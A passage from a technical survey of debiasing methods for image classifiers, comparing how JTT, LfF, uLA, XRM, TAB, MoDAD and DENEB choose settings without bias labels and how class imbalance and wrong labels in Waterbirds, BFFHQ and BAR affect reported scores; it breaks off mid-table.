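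Published scores for JTT and LfF without validation labels vary widely. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) lists each method twice, once with these labels and once without, using figures copied from earlier work.

| Source | JTT, labels | JTT, no labels | LfF, labels | LfF, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.7% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 44.1% |
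| Pezeshki and colleagues | 86.7% | 71.2% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | about 60% | 44.5% | about 68% | 51.1% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. The two approximate figures are the best test results among the settings tried, calculated from the price of unawareness. The last row comes from a smaller network. For LfF without labels, the first two rows differ by 31 points. "No labels" doesn't define a single experiment, because it can cover several selection rules and several kinds of validation set.

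### Three replacements for the missing labels

#### uLA: a second classifier's predictions

Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the bias label with the prediction of a deliberately limited classifier. Their method, uLA, starts from an encoder, usually trained on the training images without class labels. It freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on top to predict the class. Such a simple classifier tends to rely on the bias, so it usually predicts "waterbird" for a bird on water, even if the bird is a landbird.

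The debiased network then trains with a correction to its class scores:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat{p}(y \mid \hat{y}_{\text{bias}})\big)$$

where $h(x)_y$ is the network's own score for class $y$, $\hat{y}_{\text{bias}}$ is the limited classifier's prediction, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that 90% of the training images with the prediction "waterbird" really are waterbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the correction puts the landbird class 2.2 points behind on all of these images. For a typical waterbird on water, the correction already supplies most of the answer, so the network has little to learn from the image. To classify a landbird on water correctly, it has to find enough evidence in the bird to overcome the deficit. At test time uLA drops the correction.

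uLA uses the same predictions to choose settings. It sorts the validation images into cells by their true class and the limited classifier's prediction, then calculates the accuracy in each cell. With two classes there are four cells, which stand in for the four groups. Tsirigotis and colleagues choose the settings with the highest average accuracy across cells when there are many classes, and the highest accuracy in the worst cell when there are few.

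On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the correlation between this validation score and the true balanced test accuracy was 0.82. Training the whole biased network on class labels reduced the correlation to 0.69, because such a network can fit its training set completely and stop making informative mistakes.

uLA's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.1%. LC, a closely related method tuned with validation labels, reached 90.5%, so going without labels cost about four points. On CelebA the scores were 86.5% and 88.1%, a gap smaller than uLA's variation between runs. The comparison isn't purely about labels, because the two methods also train their biased networks differently.

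#### XRM: mistakes on images held out of training

XRM, the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, trains two networks on random halves of the training set. Each network also classifies the half that it didn't train on. If it confidently disagrees with the label of one of those images, XRM may replace the label with the network's prediction, and the other network then trains on the new label. With $K$ classes and a confidence of $p$ in the wrong class, the probability of a flip is

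$$\frac{K}{K-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.8, and a confidence of 0.55 gives only 0.1. A landbird on water may thus be relabeled "waterbird" for the rest of training, which strengthens the link between water and the waterbird class. The two networks become increasingly biased instead of gradually learning the exceptions.

XRM selects the settings that end with the most flipped labels, on the reasoning that each flip signals reliance on the bias. It then marks every training and validation image that either network misclassifies. These marks replace bias labels in a supervised method and its model selection.

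How well XRM's marks work compared with the real bias labels depends on which supervised method uses them. On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 88.1% with XRM's marks and 86.5% with the real labels. A method that gives more weight to small groups scored 82.0% and 87.3%, and one that discards images until the groups are equal in size scored 77.7% and 87.1%. Someone would also have to choose between these supervised methods without bias labels.

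#### TAB: no settings to choose

TAB, a method by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, avoids the selection problem because it has no settings to choose. It trains an ordinary network and records each image's loss after every epoch. Within each class, it splits these loss histories into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The smaller cluster should contain most of the images that the network learned late. TAB repeats images from that cluster until the two clusters are equal in size, then trains a new network from scratch.

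On Waterbirds, TAB found only 41% of the conflicting images, but repeating them raised the conflicting share of the training set from 5% to 66%. TAB's worst-group accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 44.9% for ERM and 68.5% for Group DRO. These scores are low compared with uLA's and XRM's partly because the network was smaller. The test was also stricter, because the researchers reweighted the validation images to restore the bias of the training set.

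TAB beat both JTT and LfF when their settings were chosen by validation accuracy. With the best settings tried, JTT and LfF would have reached about 60% and 68%, roughly 5 to 12 points more than TAB, but TAB needs no tuning. In a test on Colored MNIST, one TAB run took at most 2.5 times as long as ERM, while the full search over JTT's settings took almost 15 times as long as TAB.

TAB still depends on choices its designers made in advance, such as using two clusters per class and repeating images until the clusters are equal in size. It also takes its learning rate from ERM. These choices are fixed for every dataset, so nobody can adjust them to a particular bias.

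### Why Waterbirds makes label-free selection look easy

A simpler rule that needs no bias labels is to choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst class. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, used this rule for their method GERNE, which combines training updates from more biased and less biased batches. Switching from worst-group to worst-class selection lowered GERNE's worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 74.2% on CelebA, but only from 90.2% to 89.9% on Waterbirds.

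They attribute the difference to the validation sets. In Waterbirds, half of each class appears on each background, so the accuracy for waterbirds is the mean of the accuracies on water and on land. A model that fails on waterbirds on land gets a low class score, and the rule rejects it without bias labels because the composition of the set already contains the bias information. CelebA's validation set keeps the natural correlation, so the rule lacks this advantage there. DFR shows the same pattern in their table. It scores 89.0% on Waterbirds with or without validation labels, but on CelebA it scores 86.3% with them and 73.7% without.

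Newer rules also have this advantage. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) divide each class into an easy and a hard branch, according to whether the network classified the training images correctly. They use the lowest validation accuracy among the branches to decide when to stop dividing. They reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without bias labels, but they describe the validation set as balanced across groups. Results on CelebA, where they reached 86.1%, are better evidence about selection without labels.

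### How papers classify the same method

Recent papers disagree about which methods use bias labels for validation. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists JTT, with a score of 86.7%, as using no bias labels in training or validation, and lists uLA as using validation labels. According to the methods' own papers, JTT uses bias labels for validation and uLA does not.

| Source | JTT | uLA |
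|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, who introduced JTT | validation labels | – |
| Tsirigotis and colleagues, who introduced uLA | validation labels | none |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | listed both ways | – |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | validation labels | none |
| Asaad and colleagues | validation labels | – |
| Li and colleagues | none | validation labels |
| Garg and colleagues | validation labels | – |

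Because of this error, a reader of the 2025 table would conclude that JTT reaches 86.7% without labels while uLA needs labels to reach 86.1%. Under equal conditions, JTT scores 62.5% or 71.2%, compared with uLA's 86.1%. The error doesn't favor the 2025 paper's own method, which scored 91.1%, because it makes a competitor look stronger. However, that method learns part of its correction from the validation images, so on Waterbirds it benefits from their balance, as CHORD does.

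### Whether a small labelled validation set is a fair assumption

The case for tuning on labelled images is mainly practical. The validation sets in Liu and colleagues' experiments were two to ten times smaller than the training sets, and JTT worked with 119 labelled images. Testing whether debiasing has worked also requires some labelled conflicting images, so setting aside a few more for tuning may seem a small step.

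One objection is that people can label only a bias they have noticed. Liu and colleagues accept that someone has to notice the correlation and define the groups, which may be especially hard in real applications. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that requiring such labels defeats the purpose of methods meant to discover the groups. They add that the patterns that mislead a network may be invisible to people, and that different networks rely on different patterns.

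Tuning may not be the best use of the labels. Retraining the last layer of a network on a small labelled set, as DFR does, can give excellent results. Li and colleagues list 92.9% for DFR on Waterbirds, six points above JTT. A method that uses labelled images only to choose its settings should therefore be compared with methods that are allowed to train on the same images.

The assumption seems fair when the bias is known and only the labels are missing. For example, a hospital may know that its scans come from two machines but not have recorded which machine produced each scan. But many of these methods are presented as working when the bias itself is unknown, and in that case the assumption isn't fair.

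Label-free rules also rest on assumptions. Pezeshki and colleagues built two versions of Colored MNIST with statistically identical training data. In testing, the reliable cue is the digit's shape in the first version and its colour in the second. On the first, XRM followed by Group DRO scored 71% and ERM scored 37%. On the second, XRM followed by Group DRO scored 57% and ERM scored 85%. No rule that uses only the training data can distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to judge whether the easier cue is the wrong one.

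### BAR, with no validation set and no bias labels

Every option for choosing settings is worse on BAR. The official training images contain only typical action-place pairs, so choosing settings on a validation set held out from them favors the biased model. Using the official test images instead would solve that problem, but the final score would no longer measure performance on unseen photographs.

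Lee and colleagues could use the AC score only on their rebuilt version, which uses the official split in place of bias labels. At a 1% conflict ratio, that version's validation set has only six bias-conflicting images, so a single image changes the accuracy on them by almost 17 percentage points.

The label-free rules would also work poorly. BAR has six classes, so uLA would sort the validation images into 36 cells. One paper held out 195 images, which would leave most cells nearly empty. XRM would still find images that its networks misclassify, but if the training set has no bias-conflicting images, these might just be unusual photographs. Neither Tsirigotis and colleagues nor Pezeshki and colleagues tested their methods on BAR or BFFHQ.

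Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did test on BAR, selecting by validation accuracy and using worst-class accuracy as a substitute for worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.9% | 29.6% |
| LfF | 56.0% | 29.6% |
| JTT | 58.0% | 31.0% |
| TAB | 61.1% | 38.9% |

LfF and JTT barely differ from ERM here. In Pastore and colleagues' comparison, which used the same kind of network, they averaged 63.0% and 68.5%, 5 and 10.5 points above ERM. Other differences in training could explain part of that gap. But the best settings tried for LfF and JTT would have raised their worst-class accuracy to about 38%, about the same as TAB's, so on BAR the choice of settings mattered about as much as the choice of method.

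## Unequal class sizes and wrong labels

Most unsupervised methods treat a high loss in the auxiliary biased model as a sign that an image conflicts with the bias. But an image can also have a high loss because its class is rare in the training data or its class label is wrong. A method that gives extra weight to every high-loss image therefore gives some of that weight to images that don't conflict with the bias.

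### Why a high loss is ambiguous

Suppose a biased model for BFFHQ has learned only gender, and predicts "young" with 95% probability for every woman and "old" with 95% probability for every man.

| Image | Class label | Biased model's loss | Ideal treatment in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman | young | 0.05 | ordinary weight |
| Young man | young | 3.00 | extra weight |
| Young woman | old (wrong) | 3.00 | no weight, or a corrected label |
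| Young man | old (wrong) | 0.05 | no weight, or a corrected label |

A young man correctly labeled as young and a young woman mislabeled as old have the same loss. A young man mislabeled as old looks bias-aligned, so the method loses one of its few useful images. This kind of mislabeling is less common with ten classes, because only one of the nine wrong classes matches the bias.

LfF is partly protected against wrong labels because its weight also depends on the debiased model's loss. If the debiased model has learned to recognise age, its loss on the mislabelled young woman is also high, and her weight is about 0.5. But if it memorises her label, its loss falls towards zero and her weight rises towards 1. JTT lacks this protection because it fixes its list before the second model starts training.

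Some images are hard for reasons unrelated to class or label. Park, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing*, looked at BFFHQ images that briefly trained biased models had wrongly flagged as conflicting. Most were aligned images of young women and old men with deep shade, blur, strong colour or unusual make-up. Their method removes such images from the suspected set by tracking the biased model's loss over time. The loss on an aligned face tends to fall as the model gets better at recognising gender, while the loss on a conflicting face rises. Of the suspected images whose loss fell, 95.6% were aligned. On average, the method removed about 200 aligned images and only 8 conflicting ones.

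This rule probably wouldn't catch wrong labels. As the model predicts "young" for women more confidently, its loss on a young woman labelled "old" should rise, just as it does on a correctly labelled young man.

### How a rare class looks to a biased model

The waterbird class makes up 23% of the Waterbirds training set. In BAR, the diving class is 3.2 times the size of the fishing class. Mertia and colleagues describe their main benchmarks as class-balanced, but these two are not.

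The group sizes in Waterbirds are enough to calculate how this skew affects the loss. The calculation assumes a model that uses only the background and predicts each class as often as it occurs with that background in training. The last column gives the same calculation for a model trained on both classes equally often.

| Group | Training images | Loss, original class sizes | Loss, classes sampled equally |
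|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,490 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,065 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Landbird on water | about 184 | 1.92 | 3.00 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 4.15 | 3.00 |

With the original class sizes, a waterbird on water has ten times the loss of a landbird on land, although both are bias-aligned. Among the bias-conflicting groups, a landbird on water has less than half the loss of a waterbird on land. Consistent with this, JTT's list of mistakes includes nearly all the waterbirds on land but only about a third of the landbirds on water. Sampling the classes equally removes both differences in loss.

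Giving extra weight to a rare class can help, as JTT benefits from the aligned waterbirds on its list. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because a method can raise worst-group accuracy by correcting for unequal class sizes without identifying the bias.

### MoDAD's two precautions

MoDAD samples images from small classes more often when training its biased network, so each waterbird image appears about 3.3 times as often as each landbird image. As a second precaution, it uses a separate anomaly detector for each class. With a single detector, a small class such as fishing might look like a cluster of outliers simply because it makes up 8% of the data.

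Pastore and colleagues tested the second precaution by replacing the separate detectors with a single global one.

| Version | BAR, average | Waterbirds, conflicting | BFFHQ, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.0% | 84.3% | 60.1% |
| MoDAD, one global detector | 61.2% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| MoDAD, one detector per class | 69.8% | 89.4% | 68.3% |

The separate detectors account for most of MoDAD's gain on BAR and all of it on BFFHQ. But the experiment doesn't show that class size is the reason, because Pastore and colleagues never varied the class sizes. If class size were the main reason, the global detector should have hurt results badly on Waterbirds, where one class is more than three times as large as the other, but Waterbirds had the smallest drop of the three datasets. Pastore and colleagues offer a better explanation, that conflicting images stand out only within their class.

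The MoDAD paper doesn't test the effect of equal sampling separately. But its ERM baseline also samples the classes equally, so MoDAD's lead over ERM must come from something else. This baseline makes the comparison fairer than one with an ERM model trained on the original class sizes.

### What class balancing achieves on its own

If class size is part of the problem, a sensible baseline is to balance the classes and do nothing else. This uses the class labels, which are already available, so it needs no bias labels in training. Three common methods are *upsampling*, which draws images of the small class more often, *upweighting*, which multiplies their loss, and *subsetting*, which discards images of the large class until the sizes match.

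In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) found that simply balancing classes or groups was competitive with much more complicated methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. A debiasing method should therefore have to beat a class-balanced baseline as well as plain ERM. They also concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

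Balancing can also fail. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that with upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy can drop during long training and may end no higher than without balancing. Subsetting sometimes works better, depending on how the groups are distributed among the classes.

In Waterbirds, subsetting would equalize the classes by cutting the landbirds from about 3,675 to about 1,120. If the discarded images were chosen at random, only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water would remain, and the training set would lose more than half of its conflicting images. LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding only some of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one to match.

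Mertia and colleagues ran the most recent test of class imbalance, using UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures of "urban" and "country" cars. It has two bias attributes, the background and an object beside the car. They resampled the training set to a class ratio of 70:30 or 90:10 without changing how strongly the bias attributes correlated with the class. The scores below are worst-group accuracies for cars with both the unusual background and object.

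| Class ratio | Their method, linear classifier | Their method, text comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 83.9% | 66.1% |
| 70:30 | 80.7% | 87.1% |
| 90:10 | 80.6% | 66.1% |

They conclude that their method doesn't depend on balanced classes. The linear classifier's scores support this only weakly. These scores all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 62, so the drop from 83.9% to 80.7% amounts to two images. Each score also comes from a single run. The 21-point rise in the text column at 70:30 is hard to explain by imbalance, particularly as it disappears at 90:10, so chance or the choice of settings probably has a large influence on the scores.

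The linear classifier also used balanced class weights, which correct for unequal class sizes. Mertia and colleagues report its score without debiasing only on the balanced data (38.7%), not on the skewed versions, so their results don't show whether imbalance makes the bias itself more harmful.

### How few wrong labels it takes

Wrong class labels can harm unsupervised debiasing more than ordinary training. If 1% of BFFHQ's 19,200 training labels were wrong at random, 192 images would be mislabelled, twice the number of conflicting images. This error rate would barely affect ERM. But a method that selects images with high losses would find about 191 mislabelled aligned images and 95 correctly labelled conflicting ones, so two-thirds of the images it selected would be mislabelled.

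For two classes, let $\rho$ be the conflict ratio and $\varepsilon$ the share of labels that are wrong. If the biased model relies completely on the bias, the share of its errors that are correctly labelled conflicting images is

$$\frac{\rho(1-\varepsilon)}{\rho(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\rho)\varepsilon}$$

| Wrong labels | Conflict ratio 0.5% (as in BFFHQ) | Conflict ratio 5% (as in Waterbirds) |
|---|---|---|
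| 0.1% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 33% | 84% |
| 5% | 9% | 50% |

The share is exactly half when the error rate equals the conflict ratio, so more severe bias requires cleaner labels. BFFHQ is partly protected because it leaves out people in their thirties, so an estimated age has to be wrong by more than ten years to put someone in the wrong class. The error rate of its age labels is unknown.

### Three landbirds that Waterbirds counts as waterbirds

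For Waterbirds, at least some of the errors are documented. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported in *MaskTune* that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird". They attributed this to similar species names but didn't list the species or count the images. Park and colleagues name the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, and credit the code repository where the dataset's makers acknowledge the mistake.

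The cause was probably a text search. Terns are on the list of waterbirds, and the letters "tern" also occur in "Eastern" and "Western". A program that looked for "tern" anywhere in a name would have picked up all three species.

The correction also explains why papers report different class sizes. The original test set has 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds, while Park and colleagues, who corrected the labels, count 4,600 and 1,194. Both total 5,794, so 90 images changed class. The bird images come from CUB, which has 200 species, or about 29 test images per species. Three species would account for about 87 images, close enough to 90 that the correction almost certainly explains the whole difference. By the same reasoning, the training set has about 70 mislabelled images, or 6% of the images labelled as waterbirds.

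#### Effect on training

These errors harm methods based on loss less than random errors would. Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds according to the class labels, so about 95% of the mislabelled birds appear on water. A biased model predicts "waterbird" for those images, which matches the wrong label, so their loss is low. Only three or four should be on land, among the 56 images in the smallest group. JTT and LfF would therefore give extra weight to very few mislabelled birds.

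Because all towhees have the same wrong label, a network can learn a false rule about birds, which it couldn't learn from random errors.

#### Effect on scores

In the original test set, about 45 of the 642 images in each waterbird group actually show a landbird. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would be marked wrong on these images, so its worst-group accuracy would be 93.0%. The best published scores on Waterbirds are close to this figure, including 92.9% for DFR and 93.1% for CHORD. A model can exceed it by learning the wrong labels for the three species, and some papers may have used corrected data. On the original version, differences between scores near 93% may partly reflect how well each model reproduces the wrong labels.

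Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report a much larger effect. After they repaired the dataset, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with the 60% that they cite from Sagawa and colleagues. The corrected labels can't explain most of this gain. Even if ERM had got all 45 mislabelled images in its 642-image worst group wrong, removing them would raise its accuracy only from 60% to about 65%.

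A second repair may account for part of the rest. Some of the background scenes already contained birds, so a pasted landbird could share the picture with a waterbird. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed these images by hand, but don't say how many. Differences in training may also contribute, since they trained their own ERM model and ERM scores on the original data range from about 60% to 75% between papers. Group DRO reached 89.3% on the repaired version, slightly below the 91.4% usually quoted for the original, so the repairs didn't make the dataset easier for every method.

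At least three versions of Waterbirds are therefore in use: the original, one with corrected labels, and one with corrected labels and fewer images. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a trained network relied on most, then trains the network a little further on what remains. Its score of 86.4% is from the third version, so it isn't directly comparable with JTT's 86.7% on the original.

### DENEB: bias and wrong labels together

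*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) studies datasets that have both a strong bias and many wrong labels. Each problem has established methods, but they conflict because debiasing gives more weight to images that are hard to learn, while *denoising*, the usual treatment for wrong labels, gives them less weight or discards them.

They first added random label errors to datasets and ran LfF, JTT and DisEnt with their official code and settings. All three methods performed worse than ordinary training as the number of errors grew. The score distributions showed that this happened because the methods gave similar scores to mislabelled aligned images and correctly labelled conflicting ones.

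Next, Ahn and Yun tried several denoising methods on biased data with almost 5,000 wrong labels. Most removed nearly all the wrong labels, but they also removed the conflicting images. When Ahn and Yun multiplied the loss of the conflicting images by 50, the same methods kept those images and still removed the wrong labels. This required knowing which images were conflicting, so it isn't a practical solution, but the result suggests that debiasing should come before denoising.

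#### A score that ignores the label

Their method, DENEB, needs a way to find conflicting images without using the class label, since the label may be wrong. It has three steps:

1. Train a biased model on all images for a few epochs. Then, before each further epoch, divide the images into a low-loss and a high-loss group by fitting two bell curves to the losses, and train only on the low-loss group. Most of these images are aligned and have correct labels.
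2. Calculate the *entropy* of the model's prediction for every image, which measures how undecided the model is.
3. Train the final model with a denoising method, drawing images in proportion to their entropy.

The entropy of an image $x$ is

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the biased model gives to class $c$. The class label doesn't appear in the formula. If the model is 95% sure that a woman is young, the entropy is 0.20, whether her label is "young" or "old". If it is only 60% sure about a young man, the entropy is 0.67, and DENEB draws his picture more than three times as often.

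This works only if the biased model's predictions are uncertain for conflicting images. A model that relied entirely on gender would classify a young man as old with the same confidence as it classifies a young woman as young, so the entropy would be equally low for both. DENEB therefore needs a model that has also learned some signs of age, whereas BiasEnsemble tries to make the auxiliary model as biased as possible.

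#### Results

Ahn and Yun tested DENEB on four datasets, giving a share of the training images new labels at random. The new label could be the same as the old one, so a stated noise level of 10% makes only about 5% of the labels wrong in BFFHQ, which has two classes, and 9% in Colored MNIST, which has ten. Wrong labels still outnumbered conflicting images by about nine to one in the artificial datasets, and by about ten to one in BFFHQ if its conflict ratio was the usual 0.5%.

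The table gives average test accuracy over three runs. The column headings give the noise level and, where the paper states one, the conflict ratio.

| Method | Colored MNIST (1%, 10%) | Colored MNIST (5%, 50%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (1%, 10%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (5%, 50%) | BAR (10%) | BFFHQ (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.2% | 70.1% | 25.4% | 31.9% | 54.4% | 71.4% |
| LfF | 29.9% | 58.0% | 24.5% | 29.7% | 53.6% | 54.4% |
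| JTT | 63.2% | 77.2% | 23.8% | 24.5% | 55.7% | 70.2% |
| DisEnt | 31.5% | 69.2% | 22.5% | 28.4% | 55.8% | 67.4% |
| GCE (denoising only) | 19.5% | 73.5% | 25.0% | 30.7% | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| DivideMix (denoising only) | 20.5% | 33.7% | 18.9% | 22.0% | 52.0% | 72.2% |
| DENEB | 91.8% | 94.6% | 26.1% | 35.3% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

The clearest sign of harm is LfF's score of 54.4% on BFFHQ, which is 17 points below ERM's and close to the 50% expected from guessing. In Pastore and colleagues' comparison, which added no label errors, LfF's average on BFFHQ was only about 4.5 points below ERM's.

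The BAR results are weaker evidence that wrong labels hurt debiasing. LfF and JTT were both within about a point of ERM, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found almost the same result on BAR without adding label errors. Both experiments chose settings by plain validation accuracy, which favours biased models. Ahn and Yun's validation images were also as skewed and noisy as the training images. This makes the test realistic, but it also means the low scores reflect both wrong labels and poorly chosen settings. The table has no results without label errors that would separate the two.

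DENEB did best on all four datasets. It beat ERM by 53 points on Colored MNIST at the lower noise level, but by less than a point on Corrupted CIFAR-10. It classified about 52 more photographs correctly than ERM on BAR and about 39 more on BFFHQ, which are larger differences than chance would usually produce. Its lead of 30 photographs over DivideMix on BFFHQ is less certain.

Ahn and Yun describe BFFHQ's target as gender and its bias as age, the reverse of the usual task. If they trained on the reversed task, their BFFHQ scores aren't comparable with those in other papers, but the comparison between methods within the table is still valid.

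The random label errors are a further limitation, because real errors tend to follow a pattern. In Waterbirds, for example, three species are misclassified. A whole species with the same wrong label would be easier to learn than scattered errors, so DENEB's first step might keep those images as clean data.

### Errors in the bias labels

A wrong bias label marks a woman's face as a man's, or a bird on water as a bird on land. Unsupervised methods don't use bias labels in training, so these errors can't affect the training itself, but they can affect nearly everything else.

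| | Wrong class label | Wrong bias label |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised training | affected | not affected |
| Supervised training, such as Group DRO | affected | affected |
| Choice of settings by worst-group accuracy or AC score | affected | affected |
| Average and class-averaged accuracy | affected | not affected |
| Conflicting and worst-group accuracy | affected | affected |
| F1 score for finding conflicting images | affected | affected |

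Average accuracy is the safest score when the bias labels are in doubt, even though it is less informative about the bias.

For supervised methods, a small share of wrong bias labels can fill much of a rare group with misplaced examples. If 5% of the background labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong, the group marked "waterbird on land" would contain about 53 birds that are on land and another 53 that are on water. Group DRO would then focus on a group in which half the birds are bias-aligned.

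Such errors also weaken attempts to measure the bias. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a measure, $K$, of how much harder a bias makes a task. It compares how well a model trained in the ordinary way and one trained with more weight on rare groups predict the labels in the worst test group. When they randomly changed some of the background labels in Waterbirds, $K$ became less able to detect the bias.

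Park and colleagues measured something similar for their method on BFFHQ, at a conflict ratio of 1%. The method pairs each training image with one from a pool of suspected conflicting images and guides the network towards features the two share. To test how much a clean pool matters, they used the true bias labels to build pools with different numbers of aligned images.

| Conflicting images in the pool | Aligned images per conflicting image | Conflicting accuracy |
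|---|---|---|
| 10% of them | 0 | 75.8% |
| 50% of them | 0 | 78.1% |
| all | 0 | 81.4% |
| all | 0.1 | 80.2% |
| all | 1 | 77.5% |
| all | 2 | 75.5% |
| all | 10 | 70.9% |

A pool with a tenth of the conflicting images and no aligned ones worked about as well as a pool with all the conflicting images in which two-thirds of the images were aligned. So for this method, it is better to miss conflicting images than to flag too many aligned ones. Other methods may tolerate more errors, as Group DRO did with the crude list from Diffusing DeBias.

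#### Perceived gender in BFFHQ

Of the three datasets, BFFHQ has the most doubtful bias labels because they record how a person's gender appears in a photograph. A label may differ from the person's own gender, which is a serious problem for a study of fairness to people. It may also differ from what most viewers would see in the picture, which matters more for measuring dataset bias because a network can respond only to what is visible.

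Wrong gender labels in the test set would make methods look more alike than they are. If a share $e$ of the images marked as conflicting were really aligned, the reported conflicting accuracy would be

$$A_{\text{reported}} = A_{\text{conf}} + e\,(A_{\text{aligned}} - A_{\text{conf}})$$

Such errors raise measured conflicting accuracy most for biased models, because these have the largest gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy. For example, suppose ERM's true accuracies on BFFHQ were 60.1% on conflicting images and 99.4% on aligned ones, and MoDAD's were 68.3% and 98.7%. With $e$ at 5%, ERM would gain 1.97 points and MoDAD 1.52, so MoDAD's lead would shrink from 8.2 points to about 7.8. Errors of this size wouldn't change the main comparisons, but they could hide small differences between good methods.

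Wrong labels would matter much more in the training set, because it has so few conflicting images. Several people could estimate the error rate with fairly little work by checking the 96 images marked as conflicting and a random 1,000 of the others. If 1% of the labels in the sample were wrong, the estimate for the whole set would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The same check could cover age, and a similar one could test BAR's action labels, whose error rate is also unknown.

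## Whether results on coloured digits predict results on photographs

DENEB beat ERM by 53 points on coloured digits, but by only 8 on BAR and 4 on BFFHQ. Digits could still show which methods work best on photographs, but the evidence is mixed. In the most direct comparison, from 2022, the order of the methods on digits was almost the reverse of their order on faces, while a 2026 study of medical images found nearly perfect agreement.

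### Four datasets with similar names

Researchers use several quite different datasets of biased digits. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) objected in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* that papers set up Colored MNIST in different ways, and they introduced a harder dataset.

| Dataset | Task | What accompanies the class |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | name the digit | the digit's colour |
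| Colored MNIST, two classes | 0–4 or 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped | red or green |
| Biased MNIST (Shrestha and colleagues) | name the digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid | seven features, including colours, textures and nearby shapes |
| Biased-MNIST (an older dataset) | name the digit | background colour, in 99% to 99.9% of images |

The two-class and ten-class versions of Colored MNIST also differ in how well a digit's shape predicts its label. In the two-class version that *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) describes, colour agrees with the label in 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Some labels are flipped, so shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. A classifier that read every digit perfectly would therefore score about 75%, compared with close to 100% on the ten-class version. The ten-class version is still in use, and Fazla and Hashemi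 tested on it alongside photographs in 2026.

### Nine methods on digits, faces, birds and actions

Lee and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods, including ERM, on ten-class Colored MNIST, BFFHQ, Waterbirds and BAR. They chose settings by the AC score throughout and averaged five runs. The comparison predates MoDAD and Diffusing DeBias, but it covers digits and all three photographic datasets under the same rules.

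The unsupervised methods, LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble, receive no information about the bias. LNL and EnD train on bias labels. HEX, ReBias and SoftCon need no labels, but someone has to specify the type of bias in advance. The table gives the three unsupervised methods' gains over ERM, in points, at a conflict ratio of 0.5%.

| Method | Digits, average | BFFHQ, average | Waterbirds, average | Digits, conflicting | BFFHQ, conflicting | Waterbirds, conflicting |
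|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | +27.4 | −0.4 | −4.4 | +32.0 | +3.7 | +18.8 |
| DisEnt | +25.4 | −1.7 | +2.4 | +30.9 | −2.0 | +19.2 |
| BiasEnsemble | +32.1 | −3.9 | −2.5 | +37.2 | −0.8 | +28.8 |

On BFFHQ, all three methods had slightly lower average accuracy than ERM, and only LfF did better than ERM on conflicting images. From the digit results alone, one would expect all three to beat ERM easily.

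Whether the success on digits carried over to Waterbirds depends on the metric. All three methods gained more than 18 points on conflicting images, so by that measure it did. But they lost accuracy on aligned images. Half of the test images are aligned, so LfF's accuracy on those works out to about 64%, compared with 91% for ERM. BiasEnsemble was less accurate on aligned images (57%) than on conflicting ones (66%).

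When 20% of the training images conflicted with the bias, none of the three methods beat ERM's average accuracy on digits, BFFHQ or Waterbirds. On BAR, LfF and DisEnt beat ERM by about half a point, or three of the 560 test images, and BiasEnsemble tied with ERM. ERM was still biased at this ratio. Its accuracy on aligned images was 7 points higher than on conflicting ones for digits, 5 points higher for BFFHQ and 20 points higher for Waterbirds. The digit results therefore correctly indicated here that these methods may not help when the bias is mild.

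### Comparing the order of the methods

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of a set of methods. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For $n$ methods, with $d_i$ the difference between method $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The table ranks the methods by average accuracy on digits and on BFFHQ at a conflict ratio of 0.5%, using scores from Lee and colleagues. Tied methods share a rank.

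| Method | Digits | Rank | BFFHQ | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasEnsemble | 66.7% | 1 | 69.6% | 9 | 64 |
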